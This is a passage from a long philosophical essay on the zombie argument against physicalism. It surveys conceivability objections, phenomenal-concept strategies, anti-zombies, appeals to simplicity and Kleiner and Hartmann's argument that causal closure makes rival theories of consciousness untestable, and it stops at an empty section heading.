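The traditional example is the inverted spectrum, in which your physical duplicate looks at a ripe tomato and has the experience that you have when you look at the sky. She calls the tomato "red" because she learned the word as you did. Some philosophers object that human colours are too irregular to swap. People can tell apart more shades of red than of yellow, for example, and they associate some colours with warmth and others with coolness, so an inverted person's experiences would fit oddly with her reactions. Chalmers answers that this mismatch would be odd but not contradictory. He adds that we could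 imagine swapping the colours of a simpler creature that sees only two, with no such irregularities.

A partial zombie lacks only some of the original's experiences. The woman's duplicate might see and hear as she does but feel nothing in her toe. Chalmers's argument requires only that the duplicate's experience could differ for a moment, in the shade of one point at the edge of her vision.

These smaller differences are useful because some objections apply only to complete zombies, such as the worry that a zombie who says "I am conscious" could not mean anything by it. But the smaller differences also prove less. If inverted experience were possible and zombies were not, the physical facts might explain why people are conscious but would not explain why red looks the way it does. Physicalism would still be false, but much less of the mind would be left unexplained.

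### A conclusion about another world

The conclusion is about what is metaphysically possible. Chalmers thinks there is little reason to believe that zombies actually exist, and that our laws of nature probably rule them out. The argument therefore gives no reason to suspect that the woman's duplicate, if she exists somewhere in our universe, feels nothing.

The zombie argument does not support life after death either. Even if bodies could exist without minds, that would not mean that minds could exist without bodies. Kripke noted that pain seems possible without any brain state, which is closer to what Descartes wanted to show, but Chalmers does not rely on this.

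### Adding laws to physics

If the physical facts do not guarantee experience, something else must explain why the two go together so reliably. In Chalmers's naturalistic dualism, psychophysical laws explain this. He describes God fixing the starting conditions of the universe, the laws of physics and the psychophysical laws, after which everything else follows.

Chalmers's claim that there are psychophysical laws does not follow from the zombie argument. Someone who believes that God gives each body a soul could accept the argument just as easily. Chalmers believes in the laws because experience seems to depend on the brain in a regular way, and basic regularities elsewhere in nature are laws. He expects the laws to be simple, as the basic laws of physics tend to be. He tentatively suggests that they connect experience with information, but he calls this the most speculative part of his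 book.

The psychophysical laws give him an answer to William James's evolutionary argument that feelings must have effects. Natural selection could not have favoured the woman over her zombie twin, since they would have the same number of children. But if evolution produced brains, the laws would have produced feelings along with them.

That answer raises a problem if feelings have no effects. There are presumably possible worlds with our physics and evolutionary history but different psychophysical laws. In one of them, people who stub their toes hop, swear and say that it hurts while feeling mild pleasure. Chalmers admits that the match between our feelings and what we say about them seems lucky. He suggests that laws that produce this match might somehow be the most natural ones, but accepts that the burden of proof is on the epiphenomenalist. Physicalists who identify pain with the state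 that makes people say "It hurts" do not need luck to explain the match.

### Zombies for interactionists

The philosopher John Perry objected that only an epiphenomenalist could find zombies conceivable. If pain makes the woman hop, it seems that a duplicate without pain would not hop. Chalmers replies in *Imagination, Indexicality, and Intensions* that the argument has two premises. The first is that zombies are conceivable, and the second is that whatever is conceivable in this sense is possible. He points out that many philosophers who reject epiphenomenalism accept one or the other. Many physicalists, for example, think that pain causes hopping and that zombies are conceivable, but deny that zombies are possible.

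Interactionists can accept both premises. Suppose that in our world the woman's pain makes her hop by opening a few channels in a nerve cell that would otherwise have stayed shut. P includes the fact that these channels open at noon, but no facts about pain. In the zombie world the channels also open at noon and the woman's twin hops, but the opening has either no cause or some cause other than pain. An event without a cause may be strange, but it is not contradictory.

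The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that physicalists need not worry about zombies like these, since there is plenty of evidence that physics can explain human movement. But P lists all the physical truths, whatever they are. If physics can explain all human movement, the zombies' movements have the same complete physical causes as ours. If interactionists are right, there are gaps in the physical causes of our movements, and in the zombie world either nothing fills those gaps or something other than experience does. If nothing fills them, Stout's mindless builders would still put up all the same bridges, but only by an almost unbelievable run of luck.

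## Does being able to conceive of zombies make them possible?

Physicalists usually resist the zombie argument in one of two ways. Some deny that zombies are conceivable, and expect careful thought about what a zombie would be to reveal a contradiction. Others accept that the idea contains no contradiction, but deny that this makes zombies possible.

### Has anyone really imagined a zombie?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Daniel Dennett argues that people who claim to conceive of zombies always underestimate the task and end up imagining something that violates their own definition. For example, they might picture a woman who hops and swears with a blank stare, but a zombie's stare is no blanker than anyone else's. A zombie's brain would also register that the throbbing is easing, compare it with last year's broken finger, and prepare a detailed description for the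 doctor. Dennett holds that consciousness is a huge collection of capacities like these for taking in and using information. If he is right, anyone who has imagined all of them has imagined a conscious woman. In 1995 he compared believing in zombies to supposing that we could take away a person's health while leaving every organ in perfect working order.

Dualists reply that health is just the body working properly, but whether pain is just the brain doing certain things is the point in dispute. Dennett's view is close to functionalism, which defines mental states by their causes and effects. Functionalism rules out zombies, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, an opponent of zombies can't simply assume it. Dennett's warning is still a good one, since many people probably picture zombies as a bit vacant. But correcting that picture doesn't obviously make the idea of a zombie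 contradictory.

The philosopher Daniel Stoljar argues that nobody can have conceived of a zombie properly, because nobody knows all the relevant physical facts. A physician in 1750 might have thought he could conceive of an exact physical duplicate of a living cat that was not alive. He would have been mistaken because he didn't know how cells work. Perhaps our ignorance of physical facts misleads us about pain in the same way.

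Dualists answer that they don't need the details, because whatever physicists and neuroscientists discover will only be more facts about arrangement and change. The physician's mistake is different, because being alive is a matter of what an organism does, such as growing and using energy. Stoljar's objection is therefore strongest if some undiscovered physical facts are not about arrangement and change, which is close to what Russellian monists believe. Gertler adds that our ignorance also counts against physicalists, because if fundamental physics may change beyond recognition, we should be less confident that the finished theory will explain everything in physical terms.

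### A pain that does nothing

Robert Kirk, who used zombies against physicalism in 1974, now thinks the idea of a zombie contains a contradiction. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, his argument starts by adding feelings to a zombie world. If physical causes explain everything that happens there, the feelings can have no effects. So if we can conceive of the zombie world, we should also be able to conceive of a world in which a woman's brain produces pain that has no effects.

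Kirk asks how this woman could be in touch with her own pain. Conscious people attend to their pains, compare them and remember them. In each of these processes one change causes another, so a pain without effects can't contribute, and her brain must carry them out alone. But a zombie's brain does exactly the same things with no pain to attend to. The woman's brain causes her pain, and the pattern of her brain activity matches the pattern of the pain. Kirk thinks these two links are not enough to put her in touch with it. Since a conscious person must be in touch with her experiences, he concludes that this woman, and therefore the zombie world, can't be coherently described.

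Chalmers replies that people are acquainted with their experiences simply by having them, so the woman can know about her pain even if it has no effects. That is quite plausible for a pain she has now, but less so for yesterday's pain, because the pain played no part in producing the brain trace that her memory depends on. Interactionists have an easier answer. Physical causes don't explain everything in an interactionist's zombie world, so Kirk's argument doesn't apply to it. His argument is a serious difficulty for epiphenomenalists, but for zombies only if their world is causally closed.

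Alexander Carruth starts from a controversial theory that what a property is like and what it enables things to do are the same thing. If so, copying all of a brain's powers also copies all its qualities, including any painful ones, and a zombie is inconceivable. Henry Taylor objects that the argument depends on an implausible way of dividing the physical from the experiential, because it treats the physical as nothing but powers.

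### Chalmers against himself

Stoljar also argues, in "Chalmers v. Chalmers", that Chalmers is inconsistent. When Chalmers argues for dualism, he treats physics as a description of structure that leaves experience out. But when he argues that we can know about the world around us, he is sympathetic to the idea that we understand words like "square" partly through experience. On the simplest version of that idea, calling something square means saying that it has whatever property normally causes experiences of squareness.

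Suppose the table the woman kicked is square. On the simple version, we can deduce from this that squareness normally causes experiences, and so that experiences exist. A zombie world would then be contradictory, because it would have to contain square tables but no experiences.

In *Spatiotemporal Functionalism v. The Conceivability of Zombies*, Chalmers agrees that he can't hold both views in this form. But he points out that his argument for dualism needs only one truth about experience that the physical truths leave open. Even if the claim that there are square tables implies that somebody experiences shape, it doesn't imply that anyone smells coffee or that a particular dog feels anything.

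He also rejects the simple version. Squares do more than cause experiences, since they have edges that other things bump into, and space affects how things move. In a zombie world, something could still have these physical effects, and he thinks it would deserve to be called space.

Chalmers's main answer is that we have two sets of physical concepts. People had concepts of distance, duration and weight long before physics, and those concepts probably depend in part on how things seem. The physicist's concept of mass depends on the laws of physics, so that mass is whatever resists acceleration and attracts other masses. Chalmers uses the everyday concepts when he replies to sceptics about the external world, and the physicist's concepts when he argues about physicalism, because physicalism is a claim about the properties that physics deals with. Stoljar doubts that both concepts of mass refer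 to the same property. Chalmers replies that one property can easily both resist acceleration and make things feel heavy. This seems right, and it clears him of inconsistency, but it gives a physicalist no new reason to think that zombies are possible.

### Two ways of thinking about one pain

Many physicalists think it is hopeless to look for a contradiction in the idea of a zombie. They accept that nobody could deduce the woman's pain from facts about her nerves, but still hold that her pain is a state of her nerves. The comparison with water and H₂O faces an objection from Chalmers's two-dimensional analysis, so they need another explanation of how something impossible could be so easy to conceive.

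Their most popular explanation concerns phenomenal concepts, the concepts we use to think about what our experiences are like. The woman thinks of her pain as "this throbbing", while a neurologist looking at a scan thinks of "activity in her C-fibres", but on this account both are thinking about the same state. Carruthers and Veillet, in *The Phenomenal Concept Strategy*, call the approach a powerful reply to the arguments against physicalism, because it uses what is special about these concepts to explain facts that dualists say only non-physical experience could explain.

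Physicalists disagree about what makes the concepts special. In 1990 Brian Loar proposed that they are concepts we use to recognise things. A hiker may learn to recognise a kind of cactus, and think "another one of those", without knowing any botany. A botanist may know the same species only from a description. Neither could work out by reflection that they are thinking of the same plant. The hiker recognises the cactus by its look, which is a different property from belonging to that species. Loar argued that pain is an exception, because the woman recognises her pain directly, rather than by some other property.

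David Papineau compares phenomenal concepts to quotation marks. A writer can refer to a word by putting the word itself inside quotation marks. On Papineau's account, the woman's thought has the form "that state: ...", and the pain itself fills the gap. If her pain is a brain state, that brain state is part of her thought. The neurologist's thought about C-fibres contains no such state.

Other philosophers compare phenomenal concepts to the word "now". Someone with a complete timetable of the universe could not tell from it what time it is now, but few people conclude that the present moment contains an extra ingredient.

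These accounts would all explain why zombies seem to make sense. The woman's thought about her pain has so little in common with a thought about nerves that no chain of reasoning leads from one to the other. So she can think "all those nerves are firing" and "there is none of *this*" together without contradicting herself, even if her pain is the firing of those nerves. If a physicalist can predict that zombies would be conceivable in a purely physical world, the fact that we can conceive of them is poor evidence that our world isn't purely physical.

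### Chalmers's dilemma

Chalmers (2006), in *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap*, argues that no version of this strategy can succeed. Each version credits people with some special psychological feature, such as having concepts that contain the experiences they refer to. The feature has two jobs. It must explain what Chalmers calls our epistemic situation, meaning which of our beliefs about consciousness are true, which are justified and which give us substantial knowledge. And it must itself have a physical explanation, or physicalists will merely have swapped one mystery for another. Chalmers argues that no feature can meet both requirements:

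1. Either we can conceive of our physical duplicates lacking the special feature, or we cannot.
2. If we can, physics does not explain why we have the feature.
3. If we cannot, then zombies, as we conceive of them, have the feature.
4. Zombies, as we conceive of them, do not share our epistemic situation.
5. If zombies have the feature but do not share our epistemic situation, the feature does not explain our situation.
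6. So either physics does not explain the feature, or the feature does not explain our epistemic situation.

The argument assumes that zombies are conceivable, not that they are possible, and most supporters of the strategy accept that they are conceivable. It also assumes that if some facts fully explain another, we cannot conceive of the explaining facts without the fact they explain. Physicalists usually understand the gap between brains and pain in terms of this second assumption.

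The argument depends mostly on the claim that zombies do not share our epistemic situation. Chalmers defends it with Frank Jackson's example of Mary, a scientist who learns what red looks like when she first sees a tomato. When her zombie twin first sees one, she gains the ability to sort red things from green ones, and can think "I am in this state now". But there is nothing it is like for her to see red, so she seems to have nothing to learn about what red looks like.

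He also imagines a debate between two zombies. One insists that they are conscious in a sense that goes beyond what their brains do, and the other denies it. Dualists and most physicalists would back the first speaker if the debate took place in our world, but in a zombie world it is natural to side with the second. Katalin Balog disagreed in a 1999 paper. She argued that a zombie's word "conscious" would refer to a brain state, so a zombie who said "I am conscious" would be telling the truth. If so, zombies may be in our epistemic situation. Her view fits the way many other words get their meaning, but it implies that the zombie who denies having experiences is mistaken, which is hard to accept.

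Murillo-Lara objects that zombies don't share our epistemic situation simply because they can't have a kind of mental state that we have. If sharing our situation requires sharing all our psychological features, then comparing ourselves with zombies cannot show that a particular feature fails to explain that situation.

Balog (2012), in *In Defense of the Phenomenal Concept Strategy*, accepts much of the dilemma. Like Papineau, she holds that when we use a phenomenal concept to think about a present pain, the thought contains that pain. She points out that we can describe this feature in two ways. In the language of experience, the woman's thought contains something that hurts. That explains how she knows what pain is like, but physics doesn't explain why it hurts, since we can conceive of physical duplicates for whom nothing hurts. In physical language, her thought contains a kind of nerve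 activity. Physics can explain that activity, but the activity doesn't explain how she knows what pain is like.

So each description meets only one of Chalmers's two requirements. Balog thinks a physicalist can accept this if both describe the same fact. Physicalists who accept that zombies are conceivable already say that "pain" and "nerve activity" describe one thing, even though we can't reason from one description to the other. On her view, Chalmers has found the same gap again in our thoughts about pain, and it is no more of a threat to physicalism there.

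Chalmers anticipated this kind of reply. He argues that if physics does not explain the special feature, physicalists can't use it to show that the original gap is harmless. They would need some other reason to think so, and if they had one, they would not need the strategy. Balog answers that she only has to show that physicalism is coherent. Dualists claim to refute it by reasoning alone, so a coherent account of how a purely physical creature could be puzzled by its own pain is enough to block them. She admits that it is not enough to change a dualist's mind. This is a decent defence, but it gives up much of the strategy's appeal, which was the prospect of a purely physical explanation of why consciousness seems not to be physical.

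### Anti-zombies

If we can find out what is possible by conceiving of it, physicalists can use the same method. Frankish (2007), in *The anti-zombie argument*, asks us to conceive of anti-zombies. These are physical duplicates of us who have no non-physical properties, live in a world without any, and have exactly the experiences we have. If physicalism is true, we are anti-zombies ourselves. The idea doesn't seem contradictory, and even dualists usually understand physicalism well enough to argue against it. Two arguments then run in parallel:

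| Step | Zombies | Anti-zombies |
|---|---|---|
| Conceive of a world physically identical to ours. | Nobody in it has any experience. | It contains nothing non-physical, and its people have all our experiences. |
| Infer that this world is possible. | In some possible world, our physical facts hold without experience. | In some possible world, our physical facts are enough by themselves for experience. |
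| Ask what this implies for every world with our physical facts. | Those facts do not necessitate experience. | Those facts necessitate experience, so every such world contains it. |
| Draw the conclusion. | Experience is not physical. | Experience is physical. |

The zombie and anti-zombie arguments can't both be sound. The anti-zombie world has nothing added to the physical facts, so no special law of nature produces experience there. The physical facts necessitate experience, which means experience must be present wherever those facts hold. They also hold in the zombie world, so the zombies would be conscious, which contradicts the definition of a zombie.

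We can reach the same result by considering a woman who has just stubbed her toe. There is only one way for a world to have exactly our physical facts and nothing further, and that world contains a physical duplicate of her. If the duplicate is in pain, zombies are impossible, and if she isn't, anti-zombies are impossible.

At least one of three claims must therefore be false: that zombies are conceivable, that anti-zombies are conceivable, or that whatever is conceivable is possible. Frankish thinks the natural choice is to reject the third. Stephen Yablo had made a similar point about a god who exists in every possible world if he exists in any. We seem able to conceive both that there is such a god and that there isn't, but only one of these can be possible.

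Dualists who want to keep the zombie argument must say that anti-zombies are inconceivable. They could argue that zombies are conceivable and therefore possible, which makes anti-zombies impossible and so inconceivable. But a physicalist could start from anti-zombies and argue in the same way that zombies are inconceivable. Dualists could also look for a separate argument that experience can't be physical. Frankish replies that this would make the zombie argument redundant, since the separate argument would already have established dualism, though a dualist who had such an argument might not mind much.

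The two conceptions are probably not on a par, however. A dualist and a physicalist can both imagine a woman whose nerves are firing and who is in pain. She is an anti-zombie only if the firing necessitates the pain without any further law, and it is hard to say what imagining that would involve. Chalmers has objected to related arguments because they ask us to conceive of a claim about what is necessary, and he thinks conceivability is a good guide only to what a particular world contains. Frankish answers that we only have to imagine that the woman's pain and a certain brain event are the same event, from which the necessity follows.

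Balog, in *The Rise and Fall of the Mind-Body Problem*, separates two senses of conceivability. Something is negatively conceivable if reasoning alone can't rule it out, and positively conceivable if we can form a clear and distinct conception of it. She argues that there is no conceptual contradiction in purely physical minds, so they seem to be negatively conceivable, but she leaves open whether they are positively conceivable. The more recent versions of the zombie argument rely on the positive sense. If we can form a clear conception of a zombie but not of an anti-zombie, the dualist escapes Frankish's contradiction, but must still explain why a clear conception is a reliable guide to what is possible when the mere absence of a contradiction is not.

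### Zombies for dualists

Saad (2015), in *How to befriend zombies*, turns the method against dualists in a different way. He is not a physicalist but thinks physicalists have overlooked how many kinds of zombie there are. Many dualists hope to add just one basic kind of thing, experience, to the physical world. Saad calls this position strict dualism, and argues that anyone who uses zombies to support it will have to add several more basic kinds.

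He distinguishes four features of experience. It involves qualities, such as the blue of the sky or the taste of coffee, and someone is aware of them. It is also unified. If you taste coffee while smelling basil, you have one experience that includes both, whereas if you taste the coffee and your friend smells the basil, nobody does. Finally, something has the experience, whether a brain, a soul or something else.

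Saad argues that we can conceive of a world that lacks any one of these features but keeps those listed before it. Common sense holds that carrots are orange in a dark cupboard, so we can conceive of a world full of qualities that nobody is aware of. We can also conceive of a world in which people are aware of all the same qualities but your present experience is split into two, and of one in which an experience just like yours belongs to a region of space instead of you.

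If each of these worlds is possible, none of the features guarantees the next. In Saad's version of Kripke's creation story, God makes the physical facts and must then decide which qualities there are, which of them anyone is aware of, how these states of awareness are joined together, and what has those states. Including the physical facts, that makes five basic kinds of fact, rather than the two that a strict dualist accepts.

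Switching to the knowledge argument, another well-known argument for dualism, doesn't obviously help. Saad imagines a relative of Mary who knows every physical fact about some world and where all its qualities are. That world contains an exact duplicate of her in a room exactly like hers. She can't work out whether anyone in that world is aware of anything. Then she learns that she lives in it, and so that someone in it is aware. She could not have deduced this from what she knew before. If Mary's discovery refutes physicalism, this one seems to refute strict dualism.

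A strict dualist could deny that the features can exist without one another. An unfelt pain seems contradictory in a way that an unseen orange carrot does not, so perhaps the carrot's colour is not the kind of quality that experience involves. But she would need a similar answer for unity and ownership. If she says that the features are only different ways of thinking about one thing, she is using the physicalist's strategy for pain and nerves, and Saad doubts that she can use it for these features but reject it for pain without special pleading.

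Saad would rather accept all five kinds, although he admits that this is a significant drawback. He thinks a physicalist could reasonably find the result absurd and reject the zombie argument because of it. How absurd it is depends on how much simplicity matters in a theory.

### Should simplicity break the tie?

Physicalists often say that we should prefer the simpler view if the other arguments are inconclusive. Gertler distinguishes two ways in which physicalism might be simpler. It might need fewer basic kinds of thing, and it might need fewer basic laws, since it needs none to connect brains with experience.

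She gives several reasons to be cautious. Scientists normally choose the simpler of two theories only when both fit the evidence equally well. Dualists deny that physicalism fits all the evidence, because they think it leaves out what we learn by attending to our own pains. A physicalist who dismisses this evidence for the sake of a simpler theory has assumed that simplicity matters more than the evidence does.

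It is also unclear why a simpler theory should be more likely to be true. Arguing that scientists have preferred simple theories, and that many of these turned out to be true, would be circular. As the philosopher Michael Huemer pointed out in 2009, scientists observe only that the theories make successful predictions. We conclude that the theories are true because that is the simplest explanation of their success, which already treats simplicity as a guide to truth. Elliott Sober argued in the same year that preferring simple theories may help scientists make better predictions, but that there may be no way to show that it leads them to the truth. Better predictions don't help us choose between physicalism and naturalistic dualism, since both make the same ones.

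Gertler concludes that the preference for simplicity, in the form this argument needs, has no empirical justification. Physicalists can't claim that science supports them on this point while dualists rely on armchair reasoning. Observation alone couldn't establish physicalism either, because even if a certain kind of nerve activity always came with pain, a psychophysical law could explain the correlation.

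This doesn't make the preference for simplicity unreasonable. If someone claimed that every engine contained an undetectable gremlin that never affected how it ran, no experiment could refute her, but we would still be right not to believe her. It is hard to explain why without appealing to simplicity. But nobody has evidence of gremlins, whereas the woman who stubbed her toe has evidence of pain. The dispute is about whether her pain is something beyond the physical facts, and having fewer basic kinds of thing supports physicalism only if the physicalist can account for the pain without adding another kind.

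Physicalism may not be simpler overall. A physicalist who grants that zombies are conceivable has to say that the physical facts necessitate pain, although no amount of reasoning could reveal why. Gertler calls this a brute necessity, and dualists argue that nothing else in nature requires one. Balog reports that Chalmers defends the link between conceivability and possibility partly because it gives the simplest account of what is possible. Physicalism has fewer basic kinds of thing and fewer basic laws, while dualism has a simpler theory of possibility, and Balog finds it hard to see how to weigh these advantages against each other.

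## Could any experiment reveal a hidden difference?

Conceivability and simplicity leave the dispute over metaphysical dualism open. The most direct experiment would compare the woman who stubbed her toe with her physical duplicate. If their regions match physically from noon until one o'clock, every scan, wince and answer inside them matches too, so the comparison cannot reveal a difference in what the women feel.

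Neuroscientists might do better by studying ordinary people. If they established that a certain brain state always comes with pain, they could conclude that the duplicate is in pain without detecting her pain directly. Kleiner and Hartmann (2023), in *The Closure of the Physical, Consciousness and Scientific Practice*, argue that if minds do not alter physical events, this approach fails too and no experiment could show which theory of consciousness is right.

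### Opposite theories with the same results

Suppose a researcher touches volunteers on the hand with either a needle or a feather. They press the left button if they feel pain and the right button if they feel a tickle. The needle produces one brain state, N, and the feather produces another, F. Two theories agree about all of this but link the brain states to opposite experiences:

| Touch | Brain state | Button | Experience on the straight theory | Experience on the swapped theory |
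|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needle | N | Left ("pain") | Pain | Tickle |
| Feather | F | Right ("tickle") | Tickle | Pain |

No recording of the volunteer's nerves, voice or button presses counts against the swapped theory, because both theories predict the same recordings. The swapped theory still seems ridiculous, since it implies that she feels a tickle from the needle but yelps and presses the button for pain. We reject it because we assume that people can tell us what they feel, which the researcher had already assumed when she labelled the buttons.

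### Why the data must agree

Kleiner and Hartmann's argument begins with the fact that scientists have to store or transmit a result before they can analyse it. A hard disk stores data in tiny areas of magnetic film, each magnetised in one of two directions. Two disks of the same kind cannot hold different data unless some of these directions differ. The same is true of ink on paper and the sound waves of a spoken answer. Physical events therefore determine the data, whatever caused those events.

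If a theory of consciousness leaves every physical event just as the natural sciences describe it, it does the same for the magnetism of the disk, and so for the data. Any two such theories must therefore predict the same data in every experiment.

The formal version, in slightly simplified notation, compares two theories, T₁ and T₂. P₁ and P₂ are the sets of physical events that occur according to T₁ and T₂, and Pₚ is the set of physical events that natural science explains, predicts or otherwise determines, including events that nobody has yet worked out. The function *d* maps any set of physical events to the results that an experiment's storage device could contain.

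1. T₁ obeys closure, so there is a function ι₁ that matches each event in P₁ with the same event in Pₚ.
2. The matching can change the language of a description but not its content, so *d*(P₁) = *d*(ι₁(P₁)).
3. The matched events are part of Pₚ and already include the storage device. Adding the rest of the world's events does not change what is on the device, so *d*(ι₁(P₁)) = *d*(Pₚ).
4. The same reasoning applies to T₂, so *d*(P₁) = *d*(Pₚ) = *d*(P₂).
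5. The possible results according to each theory are O₁ = *d*(P₁) and O₂ = *d*(P₂), so O₁ = O₂.

This argument applies to any experiment, so no experiment can distinguish the theories. Kleiner and Hartmann call an assumption unscientific if it makes all the theories that obey it indistinguishable by experiment. They conclude that closure is unscientific and that researchers should abandon it when they study consciousness.

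### Which theories does the theorem cover?

The philosopher Michael Pauen raised this kind of difficulty for property dualism in 2000. Kleiner and Hartmann extend it to physicalists, including functionalists, people who identify experiences with brain states, and illusionists, who think that experience as dualists describe it does not exist. All these physicalists accept that the natural sciences can account for the physical events between a needle and a button press.

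Rosseinsky (2015), in *The measurement of consciousness*, gives a less fanciful example than swapping pain and tickles. One brain area represents a scene in fine detail and passes a coarser version to a later area, which controls what the person says. On one theory, her experience goes with activity in the earlier area, so she sees more detail than she can report. On another, it goes with activity in the later area, so she sees only the coarse version. Her brain activity and reports are the same on both theories. Rosseinsky points out that saying experience is identical to brain activity does not help, because the experiment still cannot show which activity it is identical to.

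The theorem even covers Lowe's later version of interactionism, which leaves matter behaving exactly as physics predicts. *Causal Stance* (2026) suggests a way to reject causal closure without changing physics, arguing that physics requires only determinism because physical descriptions do not contain the asymmetry between cause and effect. The theorem would still apply, because it depends on what happens and not on what causes it.

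Yet researchers do seem to test such theories against each other. Global neuronal workspace theory holds that we become conscious of something when a widespread network in the brain makes it available to many other processes. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium published the results of a test between this theory and integrated information theory (IIT), using brain recordings from 256 people who looked at pictures. IIT's supporters had predicted sustained synchrony at the back of the cortex for as long as someone saw a picture, but the researchers did not find it. Workspace theorists had predicted a burst of activity when the picture disappeared, but this was mostly missing too. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) recommends tests like this, in which each side commits to its predictions in advance.

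These results don't contradict the theorem, which applies only to theories that get the physical events right. The theories made different claims about neurons, and some of those claims were false. Experiments can still eliminate many theories by showing that they are wrong about the brain.

Even then, the predictions depended on the assumption that the volunteers saw the pictures in front of them. Without that assumption, a supporter of IIT could have replied that the volunteers stopped seeing each picture as soon as the synchrony stopped. The experiment therefore tested each theory together with an assumption about when people are conscious.

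### What happens to the odds

According to Bayes's rule, when we get new evidence, we should multiply the odds of one theory against a rival by the probability of the evidence on the first theory divided by its probability on the second.

Suppose you start out 90 per cent confident in the straight theory and 10 per cent confident in the swapped theory, so the odds are 9 to 1. A volunteer then feels the needle and presses the left button. People occasionally press the wrong button, so both theories give this result a probability of 0.95. The new odds are

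(9 × 0.95) to (1 × 0.95) = 9 to 1.

Testing a thousand more volunteers would not change your odds, because each result multiplies them by one. Someone who began with odds of 1 to 9 would also keep those odds, so the results would never bring the two of you to agree.

If minds alter physical events, experiments could detect their influence. Suppose physics gives a synapse in a woman's brain a 20 per cent chance of releasing its chemical messenger, but an interactionist theory predicts 30 per cent when she intends to speak. In 100 trials in which she intends to speak, the synapse releases its messenger 30 times. This result is about 17 times more likely on the interactionist theory, since (0.3/0.2)³⁰ × (0.7/0.8)⁷⁰ ≈ 17. If you had thought the odds were 100 to 1 against the interactionist theory, they would now be about 6 to 1 against. A second batch of trials with the same result would make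 them nearly 3 to 1 in its favour.

The 9 to 1 odds in favour of the straight theory must therefore come from something other than the button presses, such as a preference for simple theories or a belief that people's reports match their experiences.

### Taking people at their word

Consciousness researchers openly rely on such beliefs. Chalmers, quoted in Gamez's *The measurement of consciousness* (2014), calls them "preexperimental bridging principles", meaning criteria for judging from the outside whether someone is conscious, and of what. Gamez assumes, for example, that people can in principle report every detail of their experience. Rosseinsky replies that, before any experiment begins, this assumption rules out the theory that some details are unreportable.

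It can also make an experiment misleading. Gamez suggests comparing seen scenes with imagined ones. Suppose experience accompanies activity in both of Rosseinsky's visual areas, and imagining a scene activates only the later one. We would then experience imagined scenes in less detail than seen ones, but our reports, which come from the later area, would not reflect this. A researcher who assumed reports are complete would wrongly conclude that the earlier area contributes nothing to experience.

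Some experiments track what people see without asking them, but these still depend on earlier reports. When each eye sees a different moving pattern, people are usually aware of only one at a time, and their eyes make small involuntary movements that follow it. As Kleiner and Hoel (2020) explain in *Falsification and consciousness*, before researchers could use these movements to track what people see, they had to establish that the movements match what people say they see. The movements are therefore only as good a guide to experience as the reports were.

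So the experiments assume a link between reports and experience without testing it, though the assumption isn't arbitrary. *Integrated Information Theory and the Phenomenal Binding Problem* argues that we can still weigh such principles against their rivals and combine them with other claims to make testable predictions. It compares them to the assumption that our senses do not deceive us when we read an instrument. The comparison is fair up to a point, but a colleague or a camera can usually catch a misread dial, whereas if closure is true, nothing could ever catch a mistake about how reports relate to experience.

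### Does the argument prove too much?

Thermometer readings, like button presses, are physical events that people record in ink or on hard disks. So if Kleiner and Hartmann's argument worked, it might seem that no experiment could distinguish two theories of temperature either. That would be absurd, because physicists discovered what temperature is.

Kleiner and Hartmann reply that temperature is different because thermodynamics has its own laws, which don't refer to molecules. Physicists then link these laws to the statistics of how molecules move. Anyone who changed the link would also have to change the statistics to keep the thermodynamic laws true. Rival theories of temperature therefore have different implications for molecules. Kleiner and Hoel add that physicists can measure temperature with a thermometer, independently of any measurement of the molecules' energy. Consciousness researchers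 have no such instrument, because the brain's physical state determines both the scan and the report.

This is not quite convincing, since a thermometer is also made of molecules, and its reading is as much a physical event as a report is. A better answer is that the argument does apply to temperature, but this isn't a problem. Someone could accept every physical fact about a boiling kettle, including how fast its molecules move, how high the mercury rises and what happens to a finger that touches it, and still insist that the kettle is cold. She would be using the word "cold" in a strange way, not proposing a rival theory that physicists need to test.

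Some functionalists would say the same about the swapped theory. If "pain" means the state that injuries cause and that makes people yelp, then N is pain by definition, and anyone who calls it a tickle is misusing the word. The theorem doesn't threaten their view, so Kleiner and Hartmann claim too much when they say it undermines every physicalist theory. The theorem is a problem for physicalists who think we pick out pain by how it feels and that scientists must then discover which brain state it is.

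### Evidence that nobody else can check

The volunteer has better evidence than the researcher. If she feels pain when the needle goes in, and can know that she does, she can reject the swapped theory, because her pain has a probability of 1 under the straight theory and 0 under the swapped theory. The researcher only hears her say "pain", which is equally likely under both.

Albantakis (2025), in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, thinks that all theories of consciousness ultimately depend on this kind of evidence. She writes that we can validate them only through our own experience, in healthy adults who can report it. Kleiner and Hartmann answer that science is a shared activity, so anyone who looks inward must store or transmit what she finds before others can use it to choose between theories. On their argument, the volunteer still has her private evidence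 but cannot pass it on.

Researchers could not find out which feeling the word "pain" names by each trying the needle on her own hand and comparing notes. They would all vote for the straight theory, but they would vote the same way if needles had always given everyone the feeling that we get from feathers. In that case they would have learned to call that feeling "pain", and they would be using their own word correctly.

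Kleiner (2019), in *Mathematical Models of Consciousness*, goes further and argues that closure seems to make communication about experience impossible. The woman's message can depend on her experience only if the sound waves carrying the message do. If physical laws form a closed system that leaves experience out, the sound waves cannot depend on it. Kleiner presents this as an informal argument that still needs checking. The argument is a serious problem for epiphenomenalists, but physicalists can avoid it by denying that physical laws leave experience out.

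### Should scientists give up closure?

Kleiner and Hartmann suggest that experimenters may have unknowingly assumed that consciousness affects physical events. If so, they should say how, and theories of consciousness should make explicit claims that go beyond existing science about what happens in the brain. If not, Kleiner and Hartmann think researchers' conclusions from these experiments are in doubt.

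Some dualists already make such claims. *A dualist theory of experience* describes a view on which experiences cause tiny departures from physical law in the firing of neurons, and ordinary physical processes then amplify these departures into behaviour. The paper says that nobody can yet test the predictions of such theories and that the evidence for closure does not rule the theories out, but it still recommends adopting something like closure as a working hypothesis.

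That seems sensible, because closure could be true even if it makes some questions unanswerable. Because of how the universe is expanding, light now leaving some distant galaxies will probably never reach us. We could not test rival theories about what is happening there today, but that is no reason to reject the physics. Closure is a claim about how matter behaves, and the evidence for it comes from physics and physiology. If it is true, researchers who abandon it will only add false claims about neurons to theories of consciousness that they still cannot test.

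Part of the problem would remain even if closure were false. Physicists might find that molecules in the brain move in an unexpected way whenever N occurs. Pain could push them under one theory, and a tickle could push them under its swapped counterpart, so the finding would not change the odds between the two theories.

### Unfolded brains

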